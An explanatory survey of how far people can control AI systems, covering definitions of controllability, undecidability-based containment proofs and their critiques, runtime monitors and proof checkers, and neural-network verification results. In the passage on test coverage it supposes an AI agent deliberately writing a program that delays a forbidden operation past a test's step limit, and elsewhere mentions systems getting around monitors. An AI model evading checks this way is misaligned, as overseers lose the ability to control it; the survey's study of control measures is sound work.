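# How far humans can control different kinds of AI system

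## What it means to control an AI system, and how systems differ

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define an artificial intelligence (AI) system as an engineered system that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set (ISO/IEC, 2022). This definition covers a program that plays noughts and crosses, the software that ranks a video feed, a chatbot and a driverless car. It would also cover a machine far more capable than any person, if anyone ever builds one. Whether people can control AI therefore depends on which system is meant. It also depends on what counts as control and on which people are meant, since a driverless car's passenger, its manufacturer and the transport ministry can each influence it in different ways.

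These qualifications matter because people repeatedly claim in public debate that nobody can control any AI, whatever its type or use. Evidence can count for or against this claim only once "control" is defined, and the literature defines it in several ways.

### Three meanings of control

Control engineering, the field that produced the thermostat and the autopilot, defines control fairly exactly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a textbook formula in which the aim is to make an output behave as desired by manipulating an input. A system is controllable in this sense if, from any starting point, some permitted input will bring it to the chosen output. A room with a heater but no cooler is not controllable, because the heater can warm a cold room to 20°C but cannot bring the room down from 30°C on a hot day. The test concerns only whether a suitable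 input exists. There may be a prompt that would make a chatbot produce a particular sentence, even if the user never finds it.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, use "controllability" for the power to halt, override, redirect or restrict a system while it is running. They add that the system should stay useful when nobody is exercising that power, which rules out a machine that does nothing. They also require that a restriction still bind after many further steps. They distinguish controllability from alignment, the effort to give a system the objectives and habits that people want it to have. A system that behaves well on average may still carry on when someone orders it to stop.

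Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, appear to contradict this. They call alignment with the developer sufficient for control but not necessary, because outside safeguards might hold an unaligned system in check. The two papers mostly differ in what they mean by alignment. For Uuk and colleagues, an aligned system robustly pursues what its developers intend, so developers who intend to have a working stop button would have one. Li and colleagues mean existing training methods, which make good behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it.

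Chin and colleagues prefer a much wider sense of control. They consider people in control if they can set goals that they could plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway, and then achieve those goals reliably. This is control over one's own affairs more than over the machine. Their example is a farmer who brings in a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

Even in ordinary cases, someone can have control in one of the three senses but not in another. A passenger with an emergency button can stop a driverless car but cannot steer it. Someone who downloads an image generator may be able to get almost any picture from it, while the company that made it cannot shut down that copy. A video company may be able to adjust its recommendation software and switch it off at will, yet still fail to get what it wanted, such as subscribers who stay, because it gave the software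 the wrong goal. Someone can also have control in the wide sense without having it in the narrow ones. The shepherd in Chin and colleagues' paper moves the flock with a dog but has no direct control over each sheep.

### The four conditions of Chin and colleagues

Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person, a firm or a state, from the system it uses to achieve that goal. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. An entity does not control an outcome that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, or one that it gets by luck, such as a single win in a fair lottery.

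Being in control has four conditions, and an office with a thermostat illustrates most of them. The entity must be able to set goals and to reset them. A manager who wants the office between 18°C and 22°C has set a goal, but a manager who cannot change it when the firm turns the room into a cold store does not meet this condition, however well the heating works. The system needs a working control loop, which is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A faulty thermometer is enough to break it. The system also needs requisite variety, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's term for responses that are varied, strong and quick enough for whatever the surroundings may bring. A boiler too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Only the variety that the system will actually use counts, so a powerful boiler may fail in the same blizzard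 if someone has set it never to run at full power.

The remaining condition is that the goals of the parts align well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery firm needs drivers who intend to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the firm whether a driver also wants to learn the guitar. This condition often conflicts with requisite variety. Rules that keep drivers working toward the firm's goals tend to limit what they can do when a road closes, while more discretion gives them more ways to depart from those goals. Deciding how many permissions to give a piece of software involves much the same tradeoff.

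The relation between goals and systems can be written as a function f(g, s), which is "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity controls a goal g if it has available some system s for which f(g, s) = "yes". It is in control without qualification if it only ever takes up pairs (g, s) for which f(g, s) = "yes". An entity can therefore control a goal without controlling its sub-goals. A firm, for example, can get its parcels delivered while the driver decides how to drive. According to Chin and colleagues, control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and a loss of control at a lower level need not spread to higher ones.

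The formula is more precise than the idea behind it, because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. Two observers may therefore disagree about whether f(g, s) is yes, and on a strict reading a single rash goal would put anybody out of control. The definition is also so broad that, as Chin and colleagues stress, people can lose control in this sense through AI of quite modest ability and without any machine gaining control of anything. The off switch may still work in such cases.

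### A car that receives the order to stop

Even when a person has clear authority over a machine, the machine can interpret an order in different ways. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), which argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, gives the example of someone in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car brakes immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that they probably need a toilet, and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

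Uuk and colleagues adopt the scheme but rename aligned control "intention-based" to distinguish it from alignment in general. In their view, giving a system more latitude to interpret requests reduces the harm from taking people literally, but makes the system's behaviour harder to predict and therefore to steer. Explicit control also involves a paradox, because no system can carry out the order "Disobey me". But this shows only that no machine can obey every order a person might give. A machine can still obey orders such as "stop", which contain no paradox.

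A car can be under different types of control for different purposes. A passenger may well want the car to interpret ordinary requests flexibly but obey the emergency button literally. If the car treats the button only as evidence of what the passenger wants, the passenger no longer has runtime authority, even if the car guesses correctly.

### A definition for engineers, and a demand for responsibility

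People who build and test equipment need a more precise definition of control. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The system must be able to represent its states to the controller, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions so that its state changes. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so a second program could be the controller. Controllers act through control points, such as a switch or a software function, and a transfer of control hands those points from one controller to another. A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. A drone that has lost its radio link above a crowd would meet this definition, even if every component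 works as designed.

This is close to runtime authority, and sensibly adds that the controller must be able to see what the system is doing. It does not require the controller to understand what they see. The phrase "meaningful human control" reflects concern about that gap. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to the debate over autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013. On the paper's account, people must understand how the system reaches its decisions, be able to intervene effectively, and answer for the outcome. An officer who approves targets that nobody could assess in the time allowed might meet both of ISO/IEC's conditions but would not have meaningful human control. The phrase still has no agreed definition and is not part of international humanitarian law.

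Controllability is how far a specified person or body can make a system behave in a chosen way, keep it within limits, and stop it. Comparing systems as different as a video feed and a car requires a definition that allows for degrees of control and specifies who has it. The controller may be the developer who makes the system, the deployer who puts it into service, the operator who runs it from day to day, the user, or a government.

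### The main types of system

People write every rule in a fixed rule-based program, and the same input normally gives the same output. Yampolskiy describes a tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) program as fully controllable, and a person can verify it by checking its source code. Expert systems are similar but often larger, and apply the collected knowledge of human specialists to problems in one domain.

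A recommender system ranks items such as videos or posts for each user, usually by predicted responses such as the chance of a click. The developer decides which responses to predict and how much weight to give each. Users influence the ranking through settings and, often without meaning to, through their behaviour.

Generators produce text or images from a prompt. They have learned from examples, so no programmer wrote the rule that turns a given prompt into a given output. Many count as general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Developers of these systems cannot list in advance everything that users will ask.

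An agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human input between steps. It is often a text generator connected to a program that carries out its outputs as commands. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer after reading it, but an agent may act on a bad output before anyone has read it.

AI also runs inside machines such as cars, surgical robots and weapons, where the software reads sensors and drives motors. The harm a mistake can do there depends partly on the machine's mass and speed. Trading programs and medical software have no machinery of their own, but they are similar when they place orders or set doses directly.

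Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Yampolskiy focuses on a version that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who could control this worst case could also control easier ones. But an obstacle to controlling a superintelligence may not prevent people from controlling a simpler system, such as a thermostat.

### The features that vary

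Some differences lie in the system itself, such as whether it keeps learning while in use and how many outputs it can produce. Many systems keep the same parameters until their developer issues a new version. Others undergo what ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls continuous learning, which means that training continues while the system is in use, so a test made in March may no longer describe the system in June. The range of possible outputs also varies. Noughts and crosses offers at most nine moves at a time, and a recommender can only reorder the items in its catalogue. A text generator that picks 100 word fragments in succession from a stock of 50,000 can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰ sequences, roughly 10⁴⁷⁰, so nobody can inspect them all beforehand.

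Opacity matters because a controller who cannot tell why a system acted will have trouble predicting what it will do next. Liu and Xu contrast older automation, whose fixed rules an engineer could read, with systems that derive their decisions from data in ways that are often hard to follow. ISO/IEC's 2024 specification treats controllability as important for such systems, whose underlying techniques do not allow a full explanation.

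Autonomy is harder to define because the word has a strict and a loose use. ISO/IEC's vocabulary reserves it for a system that can change its own intended domain of use or goal without outside intervention or oversight. By that standard, a driverless taxi that only takes people where they ask to go is not autonomous. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses the word for the capacity to act without external direction, and adapts the car industry's levels of automation into a six-level scale. At A.0, the system acts only as its principal, the person or body it works for, dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but still relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at A.5 it works without any oversight. This graded use is more helpful for comparing products.

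AI systems also differ in their deployment context, which includes the setting in which people run them and the tools and permissions they are given. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) recommends that policymakers start with this context because so much remains uncertain about what AI systems can do and tend to do. A supervisor who needs a second to react cannot veto each order from a program that sends a thousand a second, and must set limits in advance or leave the monitoring to another machine. People can reverse some actions, such as deleting a draft, but not others, such as firing a bullet. Permissions determine whether an assistant can only read a mailbox or can also send and delete messages. The number of copies matters too, because a flaw in one car's software affects the whole fleet, but a single update may fix every car it reaches.

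Control also depends on who holds the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it over a network, so the provider can restrict it, change it or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the trained parameters, and anyone can copy, run and alter them. This shifts some control to whoever runs a copy. A hospital that runs its own copy, for example, does not have to worry that the developer will change it, but the developer can no longer withdraw it.

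Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine two of these matters, how much an agent can change and in what kind of environment, into a single score for its efficacy, from 0 to 5:

| What the agent can do | Simulated environment | Mediated environment (people carry out its outputs) | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate impact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
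| Comprehensive impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A weak agent in the physical world thus scores the same as one that can do anything inside a simulation that its operators can reset. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores as a rule of thumb, and the columns have no place for a program that sends orders straight to a stock exchange. Such a program moves no physical object and needs no human intermediary, but its trades are real and may be hard to undo. Their more lasting point is that the same underlying model can belong in very different cells, depending on its tools and access. Without tools, it drafts an email that a person may or may not send, but with the password to the mailbox it can send the email itself.

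## Impossibility proofs and what they cover

The most general arguments that people cannot control AI rest on mathematical results from the 1930s to the 1950s about what one computer program can determine about another. Nobody seriously disputes these results, but people disagree about which AI systems they apply to and whether controlling a system requires what they prove impossible.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

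A computer program either finishes or runs forever. A program that prints the prime numbers below 100 finishes, but one that prints all the prime numbers runs forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. No such procedure exists, a result that computer scientists usually credit to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

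The proof assumes that such a procedure, H, exists and then constructs a program G that H gets wrong. G takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. G then loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G is given its own text, H's output is about G itself, and G does the opposite, so H is wrong either way. A program like G can be constructed for any H, so no procedure can be right about every program.

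H may still be right about nearly all the programs that people write. We can also confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting until it does. But no general method can confirm that a program will never halt. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to waiting for a kettle, which can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X. Suppose a checker could always answer this correctly. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program that runs M on w without showing any output, then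 prints X. The new program prints X if M halts on w, and prints nothing otherwise. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. This argument does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) replace the letter X with harm to humans. They model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Because of the second condition, never switching the machine on would not count as containment, even though it would prevent all harm.

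The strategy uses two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the program if the result is "true" and runs it if the result is "false". The strategy therefore works only if someone can write Harm.

To show that nobody can, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I:

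1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a command that harms humans and finishes in a finite time.

Suppose Harm exists and is always correct, and apply it to HaltHarm. The second line of HaltHarm runs only if T halts on I. Running T cannot itself hurt anyone, because T is a Turing machine, an abstract computer with no connection to the outside world. Harm therefore returns "true" exactly when T halts on I. This means Harm would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible.

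This proof does not depend on intelligence, and HaltHarm is two lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the proof to superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which means that it can run any program that arrives as data, and that D includes all the inputs such a machine can take. They also assume that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. The proof then applies even to a single, fixed R, because HaltHarm may arrive as part of its input.

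Alfonseca and colleagues concede that programmers already cope with other undecidable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. At best, they write, this would leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They also grant that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, works for highly restricted classes of programs and has been useful in train scheduling. They observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

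Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver as one illustration. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all those with a given number of internal states. In 2021 nobody had settled which five-state machine this was, and they reasoned that inspecting a superintelligence must be harder still. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, since no single method works for every number of states, but people can still settle individual cases.

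### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

This is also the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. The response accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, it is easy to predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

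The added assumption is meant to close this gap, since a machine that runs any program it receives brings arbitrary programs back into the argument. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that an AI system may still be too complex to predict in practice, and that this could be a serious source of risk.

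Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the idea of restricting the programs, but thought restricted programs would be too weak. In their view, people want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which require a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. The theorem does not support this judgement about usefulness. A hard problem does not always need an unrestricted program. For example, a simulation of an epidemic over 365 days stops after day 365 whatever happens in it. But nobody has shown that a system made only of such programs could do everything people hope for from a superintelligence.

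Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. But a system that is unpredictable in some respects can still be predictable in others. For example, even if nobody can foresee what a program will write, its output will not exceed 1,000 characters if the computer cuts it off at that length.

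### A checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove harmless

Undecidability rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it still allows one that rejects some safe programs and never approves an unsafe one. Suppose an AI assistant writes programs for a library, and the only safety requirement is that they never delete the archive. Before a program runs, a checker spends up to ten seconds looking for a proof that the program meets this requirement. It approves the program if it finds a proof and rejects it otherwise.

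| Program | Would it delete the archive? | Does the checker find a proof that it won't? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints "hello" and stops | No | Yes | Approved |
| Deletes the archive at once | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Counts to a trillion trillion, then deletes the archive | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the archive if it finds one | Nobody knows | No | Rejected |
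| Runs the checker on its own text, and deletes the archive if the result is "approved" | No | No | Rejected |

If its rules of proof are sound, this checker never approves a harmful program. A checker that ran each program for ten seconds and approved it if nothing went wrong would let the slow counter through.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number that would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. The program is harmless if the conjecture is true, but mathematicians have not proved it. If somebody does, the checker could accept the proof and approve the program.

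The program that runs the checker on itself would delete the archive if the checker approved it, so a sound checker must reject it. The program then does nothing, so it is harmless, but this checker can never approve it. Pérez-Acle uses the same method to prove that any sound checker with a text of *n* bits fails to approve some harmless program of about *n* bits. A stronger checker could approve that program but would fail to approve another harmless one.

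Undecidability therefore reduces usefulness, by an amount that depends on the programs and the checker. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language. Sound methods settled whether the program would perform a forbidden operation in 98.2% of cases, with no errors. A cruder checker, which approved only systems that contained no forbidden operation anywhere, approved 71.9% of the harmless systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. These are toy systems, so the figures are not estimates for programs that an AI assistant would write.

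What matters to the library is whether the checker approves the programs that it needs. Call the harmless programs *P*, the approved programs *A* and the needed programs *O*. The library wants

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

which means that the checker approves everything needed and nothing harmful. Undecidability excludes *A* = *P*. It does not exclude the weaker condition, and if the library needs only programs that contain no delete instruction, a simple text search is enough. The Linux operating system already works in a similar way. Its checker for small programs that extend the core of the system, known as eBPF, admits those that it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

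If no program may run for more than an hour, anyone can find out whether a program deletes the archive within the hour by running it in isolation for an hour. But no method that is always right can be much quicker in every case, because a program could run the quicker checker on its own text and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers with limits of 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full period was right every time.

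Some rules are harder to check than "never delete the archive", which anyone who watches a program for long enough will see it break, if it ever does. One example is a rule that a published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. If one version of the report has stopped short of the other, an observer cannot tell whether it is finished or the program is just slow. No general method can confirm either that a program keeps this rule or that it breaks it. The same is true of a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer.

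### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build AI from a finite set of models and operations already proved to have the desired property, instead of building an arbitrary AI and trying to verify it afterwards. If developers combine these parts only in ways that preserve the property, they can build infinitely many systems that are each proved to have it. The paper's simplest example is a network that reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The raw output might be any number, but a final step clips it to the range from 0 to 1, which guarantees a valid probability whatever the network has learned.

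They also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, and in principle a computer could try each one and pass the network's output to a "judge", a function that returns "true" for acceptable outputs. A text generator has far too many possible prompts for this to work in practice.

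A less demanding method is to run the judge while the system is in use. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a stock answer known to be acceptable. This works only if the model halts, since otherwise the judge may never receive an output to check. Agents may not halt, because they call a model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

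Melo and colleagues stress that halting only makes it decidable whether a system behaves well, and that the same construction could produce a system that provably misbehaves. Somebody also has to write the judge, which they call the main difficulty in practice. Halting alone is also not quite sufficient for decidability. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number *n* and outputs 1 if some machine M halts within *n* steps, and 0 otherwise. The program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 amounts to solving the halting problem. Exhaustive checking therefore needs a limit on the inputs as well as on the running time.

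### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that this appeal to finite machines fails. The argument begins with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. Such a structure can represent a computer with a fixed amount of memory. A computer can test whether a logical statement is true of one given structure by going through every possibility, but Trakhtenbrot showed that no procedure can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure.

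This proof also relies on the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, a logical statement can describe a complete run of M, from its starting position to a halt, on a grid of times and memory cells. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M halts, so the statement's negation is true of all finite structures exactly when M never halts. Any method for listing all such truths could therefore confirm that a program never halts, and no general method can do that.

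Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can check the safety of any one finite machine, though perhaps only with enormous resources, but cannot check safety across all finite machines. A system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them, so a certificate for its current version is not enough. This only partly answers Melo and colleagues, who propose building systems whose properties have proofs rather than testing arbitrary statements about all finite machines. Such a proof can cover machines of every size; for example, the clipped output lies between 0 and 1 however large the network is.

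Another theorem covers systems that modify themselves. Suppose a rule turns each version of a system into the next, and whether a version is safe depends only on its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its status, meaning that the program is safe both before and after the change or unsafe both before and after. The proof assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. It applies Rice's theorem to the preservation of this status instead of to safety itself.

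Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion from this that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be. Only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing could then be given lasting certification, and the paper equates these with narrow AI.

This does not follow, as an example in the same paper shows. There, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and Φ restricts each program so that it can answer only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one will not be. But nobody can decide in general whether the current version is safe. A weaker claim does hold, because some rules make the safety of the next version depend on whether an arbitrary program halts. Other systems can keep changing and remain provably safe, such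 as a program that replaces itself every day with one that prints the next whole number.

Equating unchanging systems with narrow AI is also misleading. General-purpose models whose parameters stay fixed between releases are unchanging in the paper's sense, and so "narrow", even though they can write poetry and computer code. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the theorem does not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this would somewhat limit the system's ability to improve itself.

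### Certifying in advance and controlling

People may still be able to control a system that nobody can certify in advance, and Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that uncertifiable systems are unsafe. Controllability includes keeping a system within limits and stopping it, and a controller can often do both without predicting what the system will do. For example, a timer can halt any program after an hour, even though no procedure can tell for every program whether it will halt on its own.

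A monitor can enforce a limit in the same way. If every command to delete the archive has to pass through a component that blocks it, the archive survives whatever the program tries to do. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) works out which rules each method can enforce. A checker that only reads the program's text can exactly enforce the decidable rules and no others. A monitor can enforce some undecidable ones, including "never delete the archive". It could contain HaltHarm by letting T run for any length of time and then blocking HarmHumans().

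HaltHarm is an easy case, however, because its harm is a single labelled command. Real harm may come from a series of steps that each look harmless, and then somebody has to specify what the monitor should block. A monitor is also of little use for the rule about the two secret memos, since it checks only one run and the rule compares two runs. The owner would do better to keep the memos away from the program.

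Gumbau Mezquita points out that if a system begins to act as soon as it has rewritten itself, it will act for a while before any check of the new version is complete. The operator can avoid this by making the system wait, which causes delay. Using another AI as the supervisor is harder. According to Gumbau Mezquita, a supervisor weaker than the system has blind spots, while an equally capable one must itself be certified, as must any supervisor above it. This dilemma applies only to supervisors that have to judge everything a system might do, since a component that blocks one command does not need to be intelligent.

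Without a certificate, people therefore lose one means of control but keep others. The loss matters most when the others are weak, such as when a system's actions are irreversible or too fast for anyone to intervene, or when the system can get around the monitor.

### Yampolskiy's thesis and the worst case

Yampolskiy argues that complete control of advanced AI is impossible without giving up safety. He uses the example of a car ordered to stop to compare four types of control, and concludes that none of them gives people both safety and control with 100% certainty. His analysis focuses on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average and easy cases to future work. He grants that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable, and describes the control of deterministic systems as much easier and solvable in theory.

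Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with the paradoxical order "Disobey!", which he models on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Gödel's incompleteness proof. But the argument applies equally to a soldier, and few people would conclude that officers have no control over their troops. Designers can also avoid the paradox by limiting the orders a machine accepts, as in a lift that can only be told which floor to go to.

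Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by considering a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He objects that such a system would serve an improved humanity whose values might differ greatly from those of people alive now, who would therefore not be in control. He sees implicit and aligned control as compromises between explicit and delegated control that guarantee neither safety nor control.

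That last step is very quick. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of a summary by von Wendt and Ellen objected that the paper deals with two extreme cases and gives no support for the claim that nothing in between can work. The reader also thought the arguments were mainly about the meanings of words. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, felt that the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. Yampolskiy also allows for a middle course, in which people give up some capability in return for some control. Such a system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk. The thesis, then, is that complete control cannot be guaranteed, which leaves room for a good deal of partial control. Whether partial control would be enough for a superintelligence is a separate question, which depends on what the system could do and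 would be inclined to do.

Yampolskiy reasons that a solution for the worst case would also cover easier ones, but a proof that the worst case is unsolvable does not show that easier cases are too. For example, mathematicians have proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations, although such a formula exists for quadratic equations.

A worst-case proof also applies to an easier system if that system has the feature the proof depends on. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues depends on a system being able both to run any program and to do harm, which has little to do with intelligence. A simple script that runs whatever code it receives and has permission to delete files meets both conditions, while a far more capable model that answers in a fixed number of steps and has no tools does not.

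How well a test works also depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, and only 1.6% of them performed the forbidden operation. A test that watched each program for eight steps missed up to 30.2% of these harmful programs, depending on their length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. Programs that evade such a test are rare among random programs, but an AI agent trying to get past it could write one deliberately, for instance by having the program wait until step 129 to perform the forbidden operation. A checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless would reject such a program.

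## Proofs that a narrow system stays within set limits

No procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, but engineers can prove that particular systems stay within particular limits. Some of these proofs cover a neural network itself, while others cover only a simpler component that overrules the network when necessary. Both kinds of guarantee hold only while the proof's assumptions about the inputs, the machine or its surroundings are true.

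### Checking every input in a region

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights learned from examples, adds the results, and passes the sums through simple functions. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. Tests show what the network does with the inputs that somebody tried, whereas verification aims to cover every input in a region, even if there are infinitely many.

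*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the problem:

∀*x* ∈ *X*: Φ(*x*) ∉ *S*

Here *X* is the set of inputs, Φ is the network and *S* is the set of unacceptable outputs. The formula means that no input in *X* leads to an output in *S*. A solver tries to prove this or find a counterexample, but it may run out of time before doing either.

A solver can prove that the output of a tiny network, *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), never exceeds 1.5 when the input *x* is between −1 and 1. A quick method first bounds each ReLU separately. Each gives a number between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The solver then splits the input range at zero. If *x* is zero or more, the second ReLU gives 0, and if *x* is negative, the first does. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the claim. The solver could refute a claim that *y*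 never exceeds 0.5 with the input *x* = 1, which gives *y* = 1.

The best current tools also calculate rough bounds layer by layer and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could require checking up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases. The problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve such problems quickly in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning they never prove a false claim but sometimes fail to prove a true one.

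### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. A prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible instructions (carry on, turn weakly left, turn strongly left, turn weakly right and turn strongly right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One requirement is that "carry on" must never get the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

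*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check these networks, which were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could analyse. Its checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks. Three tools completed all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

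A counterexample is an encounter in which the network breaks a stated requirement, though the aircraft might not collide. The developer can use it to see where to retrain the network or add a separate rule. A proof covers only the network, so it does not establish that the sensors measure the distance correctly, that the aircraft turns as sharply as instructed, or that the other pilot won't turn the same way.

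A proof also covers only the properties somebody thought to write down. The 2026 competition included 50 further checks on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

Ladner and colleagues' competition covered networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. These are some of the best results, leaving aside one doubtful entry for the vision transformers:

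| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The drone settles into a stable state | 68 proved and 12 refuted, out of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The instruction is acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction stays in range, or moves the right way as readings change | 45 proved and 17 refuted, out of 62 |
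| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel may change slightly | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label stays the same if every pixel may change slightly | None proved and 36 refuted, out of 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if chosen pixels may change slightly | 18 proved, out of 18 |

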